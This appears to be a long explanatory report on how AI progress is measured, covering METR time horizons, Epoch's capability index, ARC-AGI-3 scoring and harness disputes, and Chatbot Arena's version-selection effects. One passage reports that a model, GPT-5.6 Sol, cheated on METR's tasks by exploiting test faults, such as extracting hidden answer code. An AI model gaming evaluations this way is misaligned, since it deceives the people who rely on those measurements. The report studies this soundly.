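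A METR researcher replied that including older models, back to GPT-2 in 2019, would rule out some of these shapes. The analyst added them and again found only small differences in fit. In METR's own comparison, on models from 2019 to March 2025, exponential growth in the horizon fitted much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. METR also rejects an S-shaped trend, because it has seen no slowdown and because tiny differences in the early part of such a curve lead to very different ceilings. These are good reasons not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but they aren't evidence that there is no ceiling, since an S-curve looks exponential until it begins to bend.

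### Two meanings of "80% success"

The same reanalysis led to a dispute over the 80% horizon. Tasks that take people equally long vary greatly in difficulty for AI. In the analyst's model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. There are then two ways to define an 80% horizon:

- the "typical" horizon is the length at which a model solves a task of average difficulty 80% of the time;
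- the "marginal" horizon is the length at which it solves 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks.

Suppose a model solves easy one-hour tasks 99% of the time, average ones 80% and hard ones 20%, and that the three kinds are equally common. Its typical 80% horizon is one hour. But on a random one-hour task its success rate is only 66%, so its marginal 80% horizon must be shorter.

For one recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave a typical horizon of around 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of about 5 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes. The analyst first said that METR was computing roughly the typical horizon, but withdrew the claim after METR's researcher replied that the method is closer to the marginal one, because METR fits its curve to all attempts at tasks of each length, including the hard tasks.

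Both sides agreed that the marginal horizon is more useful, but disagreed about its size. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's, while the reanalysis got only a fraction of METR's. He suggested that the reanalysis came out so low because it included tasks whose human times are only estimates, and so counted errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty. The choice of definition matters a lot when deciding which jobs to give an AI, but much less for long-range forecasts. In one of the analyst's scenarios, based on the two faster-than-exponential shapes, changing the definition moved the average forecast date for reaching a 125-year horizon only from June 2030 to April 2031.

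### Newer estimates and the limit of the suite

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Results from the next month showed that a model's behaviour during the test can matter more than the statistics. METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite and got a 50% horizon of 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test or breaking a task's rules, for example by extracting hidden code that contains the answer. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which equals about 20 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time.

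In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks to judge whether the model would greatly speed up AI research. One task was a limited version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

METR then published an updated chart on 20 November. The full title of the accompanying post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at rating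 philosophical arguments.

Adding such tasks extends the range of the test, but it also changes what the horizon measures. If models are weaker at judgement than at coding, a suite that requires more judgement will give lower horizons for the same models. As in January, a curve that joins the old and new suites could change slope without any change in the models.

### Why the long trend is more secure

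In a post on the limits of the method, a METR researcher defends the long-run slope of the time horizon but not the exact figure for any model. He writes that he has no idea whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The arithmetic supports his defense of the slope. GPT-2 came out in February 2019 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 81 months later. If GPT-2's horizon was 3 seconds and that of Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, the horizon doubled 12.6 times, or once every 6.4 months. If GPT-2's horizon was only half a second, the doubling time is 5.3 months. A sixfold error in GPT-2's horizon changes the doubling time by only about a month because the horizon grew several thousandfold between the two models.

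Errors in measured horizons have a much greater effect on the estimated doubling time over short periods. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a horizon of about 3.5 hours, and Opus 4.6 followed six months later with a horizon of 12 hours, which implies a doubling every 3.4 months. The doubling time would be 10 months at the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval (5.3 hours) and 1.4 months at the upper end (66 hours). The claim that the horizon has grown exponentially for years is therefore well supported, but claims that growth sped up within the past year are much less secure.

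Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people could distort even a longer trend. People have completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more while being timed, and METR estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, all the newest models' horizons will be wrong in the same direction. The METR researcher credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR could then be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

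### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers can also combine many benchmark suites instead of extending one. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory to put models on one scale, even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. It treats each benchmark as an exam question with its own difficulty and discrimination.

As a simplified example of the linking, suppose two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both have a discrimination of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, a newer one scores 95% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one, and the newest scores 95% on the hard one. A score of 50% means a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 95% means it exceeds the difficulty by log(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94. The newer model is therefore 2.94 units above the old one, and the newest is 5.89 above the old one, even though the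 old and newest models share no benchmark.

This avoids the ceiling of any single test, because new benchmarks can replace old ones as they saturate. However, the links between benchmarks depend on models tested on both, often with scores near the top or bottom of the range. If the newer model's true score on the easy benchmark were 97% instead of 95%, the first gap would grow from 2.94 to 3.48.

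The size of a point on this kind of scale is arbitrary. If Epoch doubled every ability and difficulty and halved every discrimination, its statistical model would predict exactly the same benchmark scores. A point is therefore not a percentage, a share of human ability or an amount of work, and a score of 160 is not twice as good as 80. Within the statistical model, though, gains of equal size on any one benchmark multiply the odds of success by the same factor. If a gain takes an AI model from 20% to 50%, another of the same size takes it to 80%.

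Those gains may not be equally large in any wider sense. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" need an interval scale, on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. In his view, no existing measure of AI capability is one.

People often convert the index into time horizons. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon in METR's sample. This ratio is an observed pattern, not part of how either measure is defined. Epoch estimates that the index grows 14 points a year, which would mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. Naam also cites Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, who converted Anthropic's version of the index into estimated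 horizons of 30 to 40 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its own measurements reliable.

### Whose models are on the curve

Laboratories have begun to keep their own versions of the index, which rise at different rates. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 for Epoch's. The gap is hard to interpret because the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions.

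Anthropic's version shows a much larger change. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

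The choice of models can also change the trend that people see in the curve. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that a reader looking only at public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress, but he argues that the internal models rule out that reading. Outsiders have limited means of checking this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

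According to Infobae, METR added two cautions. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. The ratio of 1.9 also assumes that points at the top of the scale are worth as much as points lower down. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, but warned that those measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because answers can be checked automatically.

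### Benchmark hours and working hours

A high score on either measure has not yet meant that a model can do a job unaided. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam makes a stronger claim, using internal data from two AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicts.

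The gap is too large to ignore, but the figures measure different things. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and need no knowledge of an existing project. METR times people who are new to the work and may need far longer than an expert. Real requests can be vague or impossible, and Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks behind its own figures also changes, because people hand over harder work as models improve. This could make progress look slower than it is. The difference in level is better established than the difference in speed, as was the case when project maintainers rejected patches that had passed their tests.

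OpenAI's records also show progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the share of research tasks the company's agents completed on their own rose between March and the autumn of 2026, from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

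## ARC-AGI-3, efficiency scoring and one model with two scores

METR's time horizon depends on whether an agent completes a task, regardless of how many steps it takes. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, also counts the steps. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026 to measure how efficiently AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks. The best score was below 1% at launch and rose to 62.7% in September, when GPT-6 Astra came out and achieved that score. On the same day, ARC Prize published a second score for Astra on the same games, 99.9%.

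### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 135 games, each shown on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. On each turn the player presses a key, undoes a move or clicks on a cell, and nothing changes between turns. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, or about seven per game. ARC Prize uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The public games are deliberately easier, so scores on them run higher. The scores below are for the semi-private games unless otherwise noted.

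About ten members of the public tried each game once, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize bases its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule. Individual players often failed, though. In the data from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished a public game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

### How the score works

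For each level, let h be the human baseline, a number of actions taken from the human tests, and let a be the number the agent used. The paper's launch version gives:

level score = min(1, h / a)²

An unfinished level scores 0. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on:

game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

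The benchmark score is the average over all games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

The table shows the scores of agents that would finish every level if ARC Prize let them play on.

| Actions compared with the human baseline | Levels completed (%) | Score without squaring (%) | ARC-AGI-3 score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
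| The same number | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Twice as many | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Five times as many | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Ten times as many | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Ten times as many, with the cut-off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows what would happen in an official test. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human action count for a level.

Chollet has long defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and the paper bases the score on that definition. An agent that tries moves blindly until something works has learned less from each move than a person has. The paper justifies squaring by arguing that half credit for taking twice as many actions as a person would be too generous.

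Squaring also changes the shape of the progress curve. Suppose successive models all finish every level, and each needs half as many actions as the one before, from ten times the human number down to 1.25 times. Their scores would be 1%, 4%, 16% and 64%, while a completion curve would stay at 100%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the rule penalises exploration in the same way. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that spends 10 extra actions learning how the game works scores 44%. The baseline does include some exploration, because the human players were also seeing the game for the first time.

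The weights lower the score of an agent that gets only partway. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 4.8% of the total and the last 28.6%. An agent that plays the first three levels as efficiently as the baseline and then gets stuck completes half the levels but scores 28.6%.

### What the April rescoring changed

At launch, the baseline was the second-best human result on each level. In lairv's Hacker News thread *ARC-AGI-3*, critics objected that this was a poor stand-in for ordinary people. ARC Prize found two other reasons to change the rule. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a very tight baseline partly rewarded luck. Players who easily beat the baseline on most levels could also score below 100% because of one poor level.

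In April 2026, ARC Prize therefore changed the baseline to the median result among the people who finished the level and raised the maximum score for a level from 1 to 1.15.

Because of the squaring, a looser baseline raises scores considerably. If h rises from 10 actions to 14, an agent that used 40 actions goes from 6.3% to 12.3% on that level. The first version of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. The April revision lists Opus 4.6 as the leader with 0.50%. ARC Prize put the net effect of the changes at about half a percentage point for people and AI alike. A change of that size would be hard to see on a curve that had reached 60%, but it was as large as the best AI score at the time.

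ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains that a game's score still cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the agent finished. Within that limit, high scores on some levels can now make up for low scores on others. In a six-level game, an agent that earned the maximum score on each of the first five levels could use 26% more actions than the median person on the sixth and still score 100%. A perfect score therefore no longer requires human-level efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize describes it as if it does.

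ARC Prize's release notes for the new scoring rules also list new versions of 15 of the 25 public games. Public scores from March and May may therefore differ because of the new formula or the new game versions.

### From 0.37% to 62.7%

| Date | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37 (original scoring) |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
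| By late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |

All of these results come from what ARC Prize now calls its Standard harness, but the prompt changed between tests. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports the rewrite. The harness passes a model's reply on to its next turn, so a model can write itself notes. The old prompt only implied this, and GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with just an action. The new prompt makes it explicit. ARC Prize estimated that retesting the six earlier models would cost $40,000 and did not retest them, so the early GPT and Gemini scores may be too low to compare with later ones.

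The two models' scores also came from different reasoning settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model was run only at its "High" setting because the testing window was short. Astra scored 62.7% at its "max" setting and 54.8% at "high". Comparing the two "high" results reduces the gain since July from 32.5 points to 24.6, though the two companies' "high" settings may allow different amounts of reasoning.

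### Failing to finish or playing badly

A model could score 0.5% by finishing almost nothing, or by finishing a good deal with many wasted moves. The cut-off limits how much wasted moves can lower the score. If the cut-off and the score use the same baseline, a level finished just before the cut-off earns 1/25 of full credit, or 4%. If Opus 4.6 had earned only that minimum on every level it finished, it would have needed to finish 12.5% of the levels by weight to score 0.50%, roughly the first two levels of each game. If it had played as efficiently as the baseline, it would have needed to finish only 0.5% by weight. In either case, the model lost at least 87.5% of the possible credit by not finishing levels.

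The later rise must also include a large gain in completion. A score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so Opus 5 had finished at least 30% of levels by weight in July. A completion curve would also have climbed, but it might have started as high as 12.5% and looked less abrupt.

Results on the public games fit this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that models had solved six of the 25 games by July, and that Opus 5 was the first to solve five of those. So in the first four months, earlier models had completed only one public game between them. On another public game, Opus 4.8 cleared three of the six levels, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth without finishing it.

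Inefficient play did matter on some levels. Opus 4.7 took 136 actions to complete the first level of a game about mirror reflections, while Opus 4.8 worked out the rule and took 24. The squared score could give Opus 4.8 up to 32 times as much credit for completing the same level.

At these low scores, a few easy levels also determine the ranking. Completing the first level of one game at the baseline adds about 0.09 points to a 55-game average. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives Opus 4.7 a score of 0.18%. Its predecessor scored 0.50%, a difference of fewer than four such levels.

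ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more moves than people, even on games it could solve. But once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. Partial credit for efficiency therefore gives little early warning, because a model scores almost nothing until it has worked out the rules.

### What the second harness adds

Some failures to finish had more to do with the harness than with the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results and identifies two problems with the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells,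 so the record could hold at most about 42 screens.

OpenAI reran Sol with two features it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

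ARC Prize tested Astra with both versions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize calls the second the Provider Adapter harness because it lets a model use the memory features its developer built, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
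| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The two famous figures differ in reasoning setting as well as harness. The adapter runs were cheaper at every setting, roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises the bottom row, where Astra with no reasoning on the adapter beat its best Standard result by 34 points. Astra should have little private reasoning to retain at that setting, so the gain probably came mostly from better handling of the game's history.

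### Joining the second score to the curve

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the "apples-to-apples" comparison between companies and now publishes both scores, with labels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement used the other score and declared the benchmark saturated.

A curve from Opus 5 to the Standard result would rise by 32.5 points in 41 days, while one to the adapter result would rise by 69.7 points and reach the ceiling. TNW found that many reports, including its own launch coverage, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison is unfair to Sol, the older model. In OpenAI's own experiment, two memory features raised Sol's score on the public games, and if they had helped as much on the semi-private games, Sol would have scored about 22%.

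Astra was still a large improvement over Sol either way. It scored eight times as high as Sol on the Standard harness, and with the adapter the score would have risen from roughly 22% to 99.9%. The harness affects how sudden the improvement looks and whether the benchmark can still show further gains.

The adapter results leave almost no room for higher scores, even to reflect differences that ARC Prize did measure. Astra at "max" used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the median person. On a level where it used half the baseline number of actions, the squared ratio would be 4, but the cap limits it to 1.15. A later model that needed only a quarter of the baseline number would get the same score on that level.

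### What counts as the tested system

ARC Prize originally planned to publish no official results from custom harnesses, and it had evidence for that policy. A harness that Duke University researchers had built around a few of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness contained human insight that helped only on some games. By July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a self-reported 100% on the public games for a purpose-built system called Tycho, more than a month before Astra came out.

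That evidence is weaker against the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategies for the games. OpenAI argues that it trains and deploys its models to work with their earlier reasoning, so a test that removes that reasoning measures a system nobody uses. Human testers, by comparison, could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also describes a dispute over whether the Standard harness was neutral, because ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already had.

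The opposing argument is that the adapter score measures the model and software together. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers objected to a headline score that relied on a proprietary layer rivals could not use. ARC Prize similarly attributes the results of a third setup, PRO-LONG, to the model and its tools together. In that setup Astra could run code, and for a maze game with guards it wrote separate programs for finding routes, fighting and predicting patrols. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness alone.

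Someone deciding whether to use OpenAI's product has good reason to prefer the adapter score, because the product includes the memory features. But that score is a poor choice for extending the existing curve, because the earlier models did not have the same help. An adapter curve would need results for Opus 5 with Anthropic's memory features and for Sol with OpenAI's. Coding benchmarks have the same problem when the harness changes.

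The boundary between model and harness may also shift. The ARC-AGI-3 paper predicts that the best general ideas from external harnesses will become part of the models' own interfaces, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. The official test would then include those ideas, and the curve would rise even though nobody had changed the official harness.

The claim that Astra is more efficient than people also depends on counting moves rather than cost. When Astra ran with the adapter at "max", it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, but that run cost about $315 per game. Its 62.7% run cost about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

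## Chatbot Arena and the choice of which versions to publish

ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores, but on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, a developer could test dozens of versions of a model privately and make only one version's score public. A curve of published scores therefore depends partly on how many versions each company tested.

The site opened in 2023 as an academic project. An investor-backed company called Arena, formerly LMArena, now runs it.

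### From votes to ratings

A visitor enters any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. Arena turns these "battles" into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors who meet in pairs. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that A wins is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

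The fitted ratings are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. The formula has the same form as the Rasch model, with an opponent in place of a test question.

| Lead in rating points | Predicted win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4 |
| 50 | 57.1 |
| 100 | 64.0 |
| 200 | 76.0 |
| 400 | 90.9 |

The formula can predict how two models would compare even if they have never been matched against each other. If B leads A by 100 points and C leads B by 100, it predicts that C would beat A 76% of the time. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction. A rating of 1,400 therefore describes how a model does against the others on the site, on the prompts that visitors enter, rather than a fixed level of ability.

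### An audit by a competitor

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site.

Arena's public data leave out private tests. To find them, the researchers sampled 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models to identify themselves. They attributed 27 private models to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. These attributions depend on the models' replies, and two of Meta's 27 are based on only one reply each. The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how Meta chose among its versions or how much it gained.

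Companies with more models in more battles also receive more of the users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. These data are useful for preparing a model because some prompts recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

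To estimate the benefit, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model, each on a different mixture of data. They then used GPT-4o to judge the copies' answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site.

| Share of training data from the Arena (%) | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | Accuracy on MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
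| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

An increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent adds about 200 points under the rating formula. Accuracy on MMLU did not improve. An AI model judged these answers, so human votes might give a different figure.

Finally, the researchers complained about how models were removed. In March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models appeared in hardly any battles, although the site's official list of retired models had only 47 names. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and 88 to 89% of the open ones.

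Removing models affects a progress curve because the prompts change over time. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A removed model keeps a rating based on older prompts, and newer models are compared with it only indirectly, through their results against other models. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one halfway through a change in prompts changed the ranking of the other three. The simulation used extreme, invented win rates, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on the real site.

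### The best of 27 identical versions

Private testing can raise a published score even if the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions have the same true rating, and the votes measure each one with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. Let Φ(x) be the probability that an error is below xσ.

1. The probability that all 27 errors are below x × σ is Φ(x)^27.
2. This probability is one half when Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/27), or 0.975, which gives x = 1.95. The largest error is therefore as likely to be above 1.95σ as below it.
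3. The average of the largest error is a little higher, because it is occasionally very large. Integrating x × 27 × φ(x) × Φ(x)^26, where φ is the normal density, gives 2.0.

The best observed score is therefore, on average, about two standard deviations above the true rating. Singh and colleagues approximate this gap as √(2 ln N) standard deviations for N versions, which gives 2.6 for 27 versions and so overstates the effect.

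To convert this into points, they calculate that a score based on n votes in evenly matched battles has a standard deviation of about 347 / √n. The table gives the expected gain from publishing only the best score.

| Votes per version | Standard deviation (points) | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
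| 10,000 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Intervals from real submissions lead to a similar estimate. In March 2025, the team submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with intervals that reached about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about 11 points, and the best of 27 such copies would score about 22 points too high on average, which would make it appear to win 53% of the time against an equal opponent.

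The identical copies scored 17 points apart, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping intervals and so were not meaningfully different. That is correct, since the gap is only 1.1 times its standard error. But a company that publishes the higher of two such scores benefits from the chance difference between them.

Publishing only the best of several private versions distorts the slope of a progress curve when the number of versions changes. If a company always publishes the best of 27, all its scores are too high by a similar amount and the slope is unaffected. If it tests one version of its first model and 27 of its second, the curve rises by about 22 points even if the models haven't improved.

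### Versions that really differ

Arena's main defence is that chance gains disappear. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, slightly below the 14 in the table, and noted that the gain falls towards zero as new users vote on the released model. If Arena pools the test votes with an equal number of new ones, the expected gain halves, and with nine times as many new votes it falls to a tenth.

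The gain from choosing a better version remains after new votes come in. Suppose 27 versions each get 3,000 votes, and their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use as an illustration. The best observed score would then be about 42 points above the average true rating. About 38 of those points would reflect a better version, and the other 4 would be luck.

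Nobody outside the companies knows the right value for that spread. The researchers describe their simulation inconsistently, reporting a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the variance arbitrarily, which is a fair criticism of any particular figure. The best real evidence comes from just two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere considered strong candidates for release. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The difference in scores is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it was probably not all due to chance.

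Arena considers this kind of selection a benefit because it helps companies find and release their best models. That is a good argument for a user who wants the model that voters prefer. It is a weaker defence of the ranking, since a company that submits one version can rank below a company whose typical version is worse. The 38 points measure an improvement at winning votes, which may or may not come with other improvements.

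### The Llama 4 version that users could not get

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because the model they had tried seemed worse than others ranked below it. Meta had submitted a different version from the one they had tried, "optimized for conversationality".

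In a response quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was a version customised for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of its battles, promised to add the version Meta had released, and changed their policies.

Collecting more votes can correct a lucky score, but it would not have fixed this problem, because even an accurate rating would have described a model that the public didn't have. A curve that included the rating would have misrepresented what Meta had released, although it would have shown what Meta could build to please voters.

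### The operators' reply and the current rules

Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any provider could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. It argued that larger laboratories submitted more models because they developed more.

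The two sides disagree less than it first seemed about the share of open models. Arena complained that the researchers had put it at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The revised paper gives separate figures for fully open models (8.9%) and open-weight models (29.7%), which add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena has since changed its rules. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records a new weighting scheme in July 2025 that gives less weight to battles between models that appear often. The scheme also widened the published intervals, which produced more ties. In September 2025, Arena began marking the scores of models it had tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Under the policy that LMArena (2025) published that month, higher-rated models still appeared more often. The current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, describes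 the chance of appearing as "typically uniform", with adjustments, and promises a public list of retired models.

The current policy also deals with the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

But companies may still test multiple versions, see the results in private and withdraw the ones they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked for the permanent publication of every score and a limit of, for example, three private versions at a time, but Arena adopted neither. The policy also doesn't require companies to disclose how many versions they tried, which readers would need to know to correct a score with the table above. The "preliminary" label helps address scores inflated by luck, although the policy doesn't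 specify how many new votes are enough.

### Length, formatting and tone

A voter may prefer an answer for its presentation as well as its content. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, tried to separate the two in *Does style matter?* (2024). It asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high, and why Claude ranked lower than many users' experience suggested.

The method, called style control, adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

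log(P / (1 − P)) = β_A − β_B + γ × (style of A − style of B)

Here P is the probability that A wins, and β is a model's strength, with one unit equal to about 174 rating points. The fit estimates γ, the effect of style, from all the votes together. LMSYS measured style by the length of the answers and their markdown formatting, such as headings, bold type and lists.

Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a lead of 70 points. A's answers are one unit longer than B's, and across all models an extra unit of length adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning. A's observed log-odds are log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, so adjusting for length leaves 0.11. With answers of equal length, A would be expected to win 53% of the time, a lead of 18 points.

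LMSYS found that style had a strong effect on Chatbot Arena scores and that controlling for length and markdown changed the ranking. If companies' newer models write longer and better-formatted answers, part of the rise in a curve of scores not adjusted for style comes from presentation.

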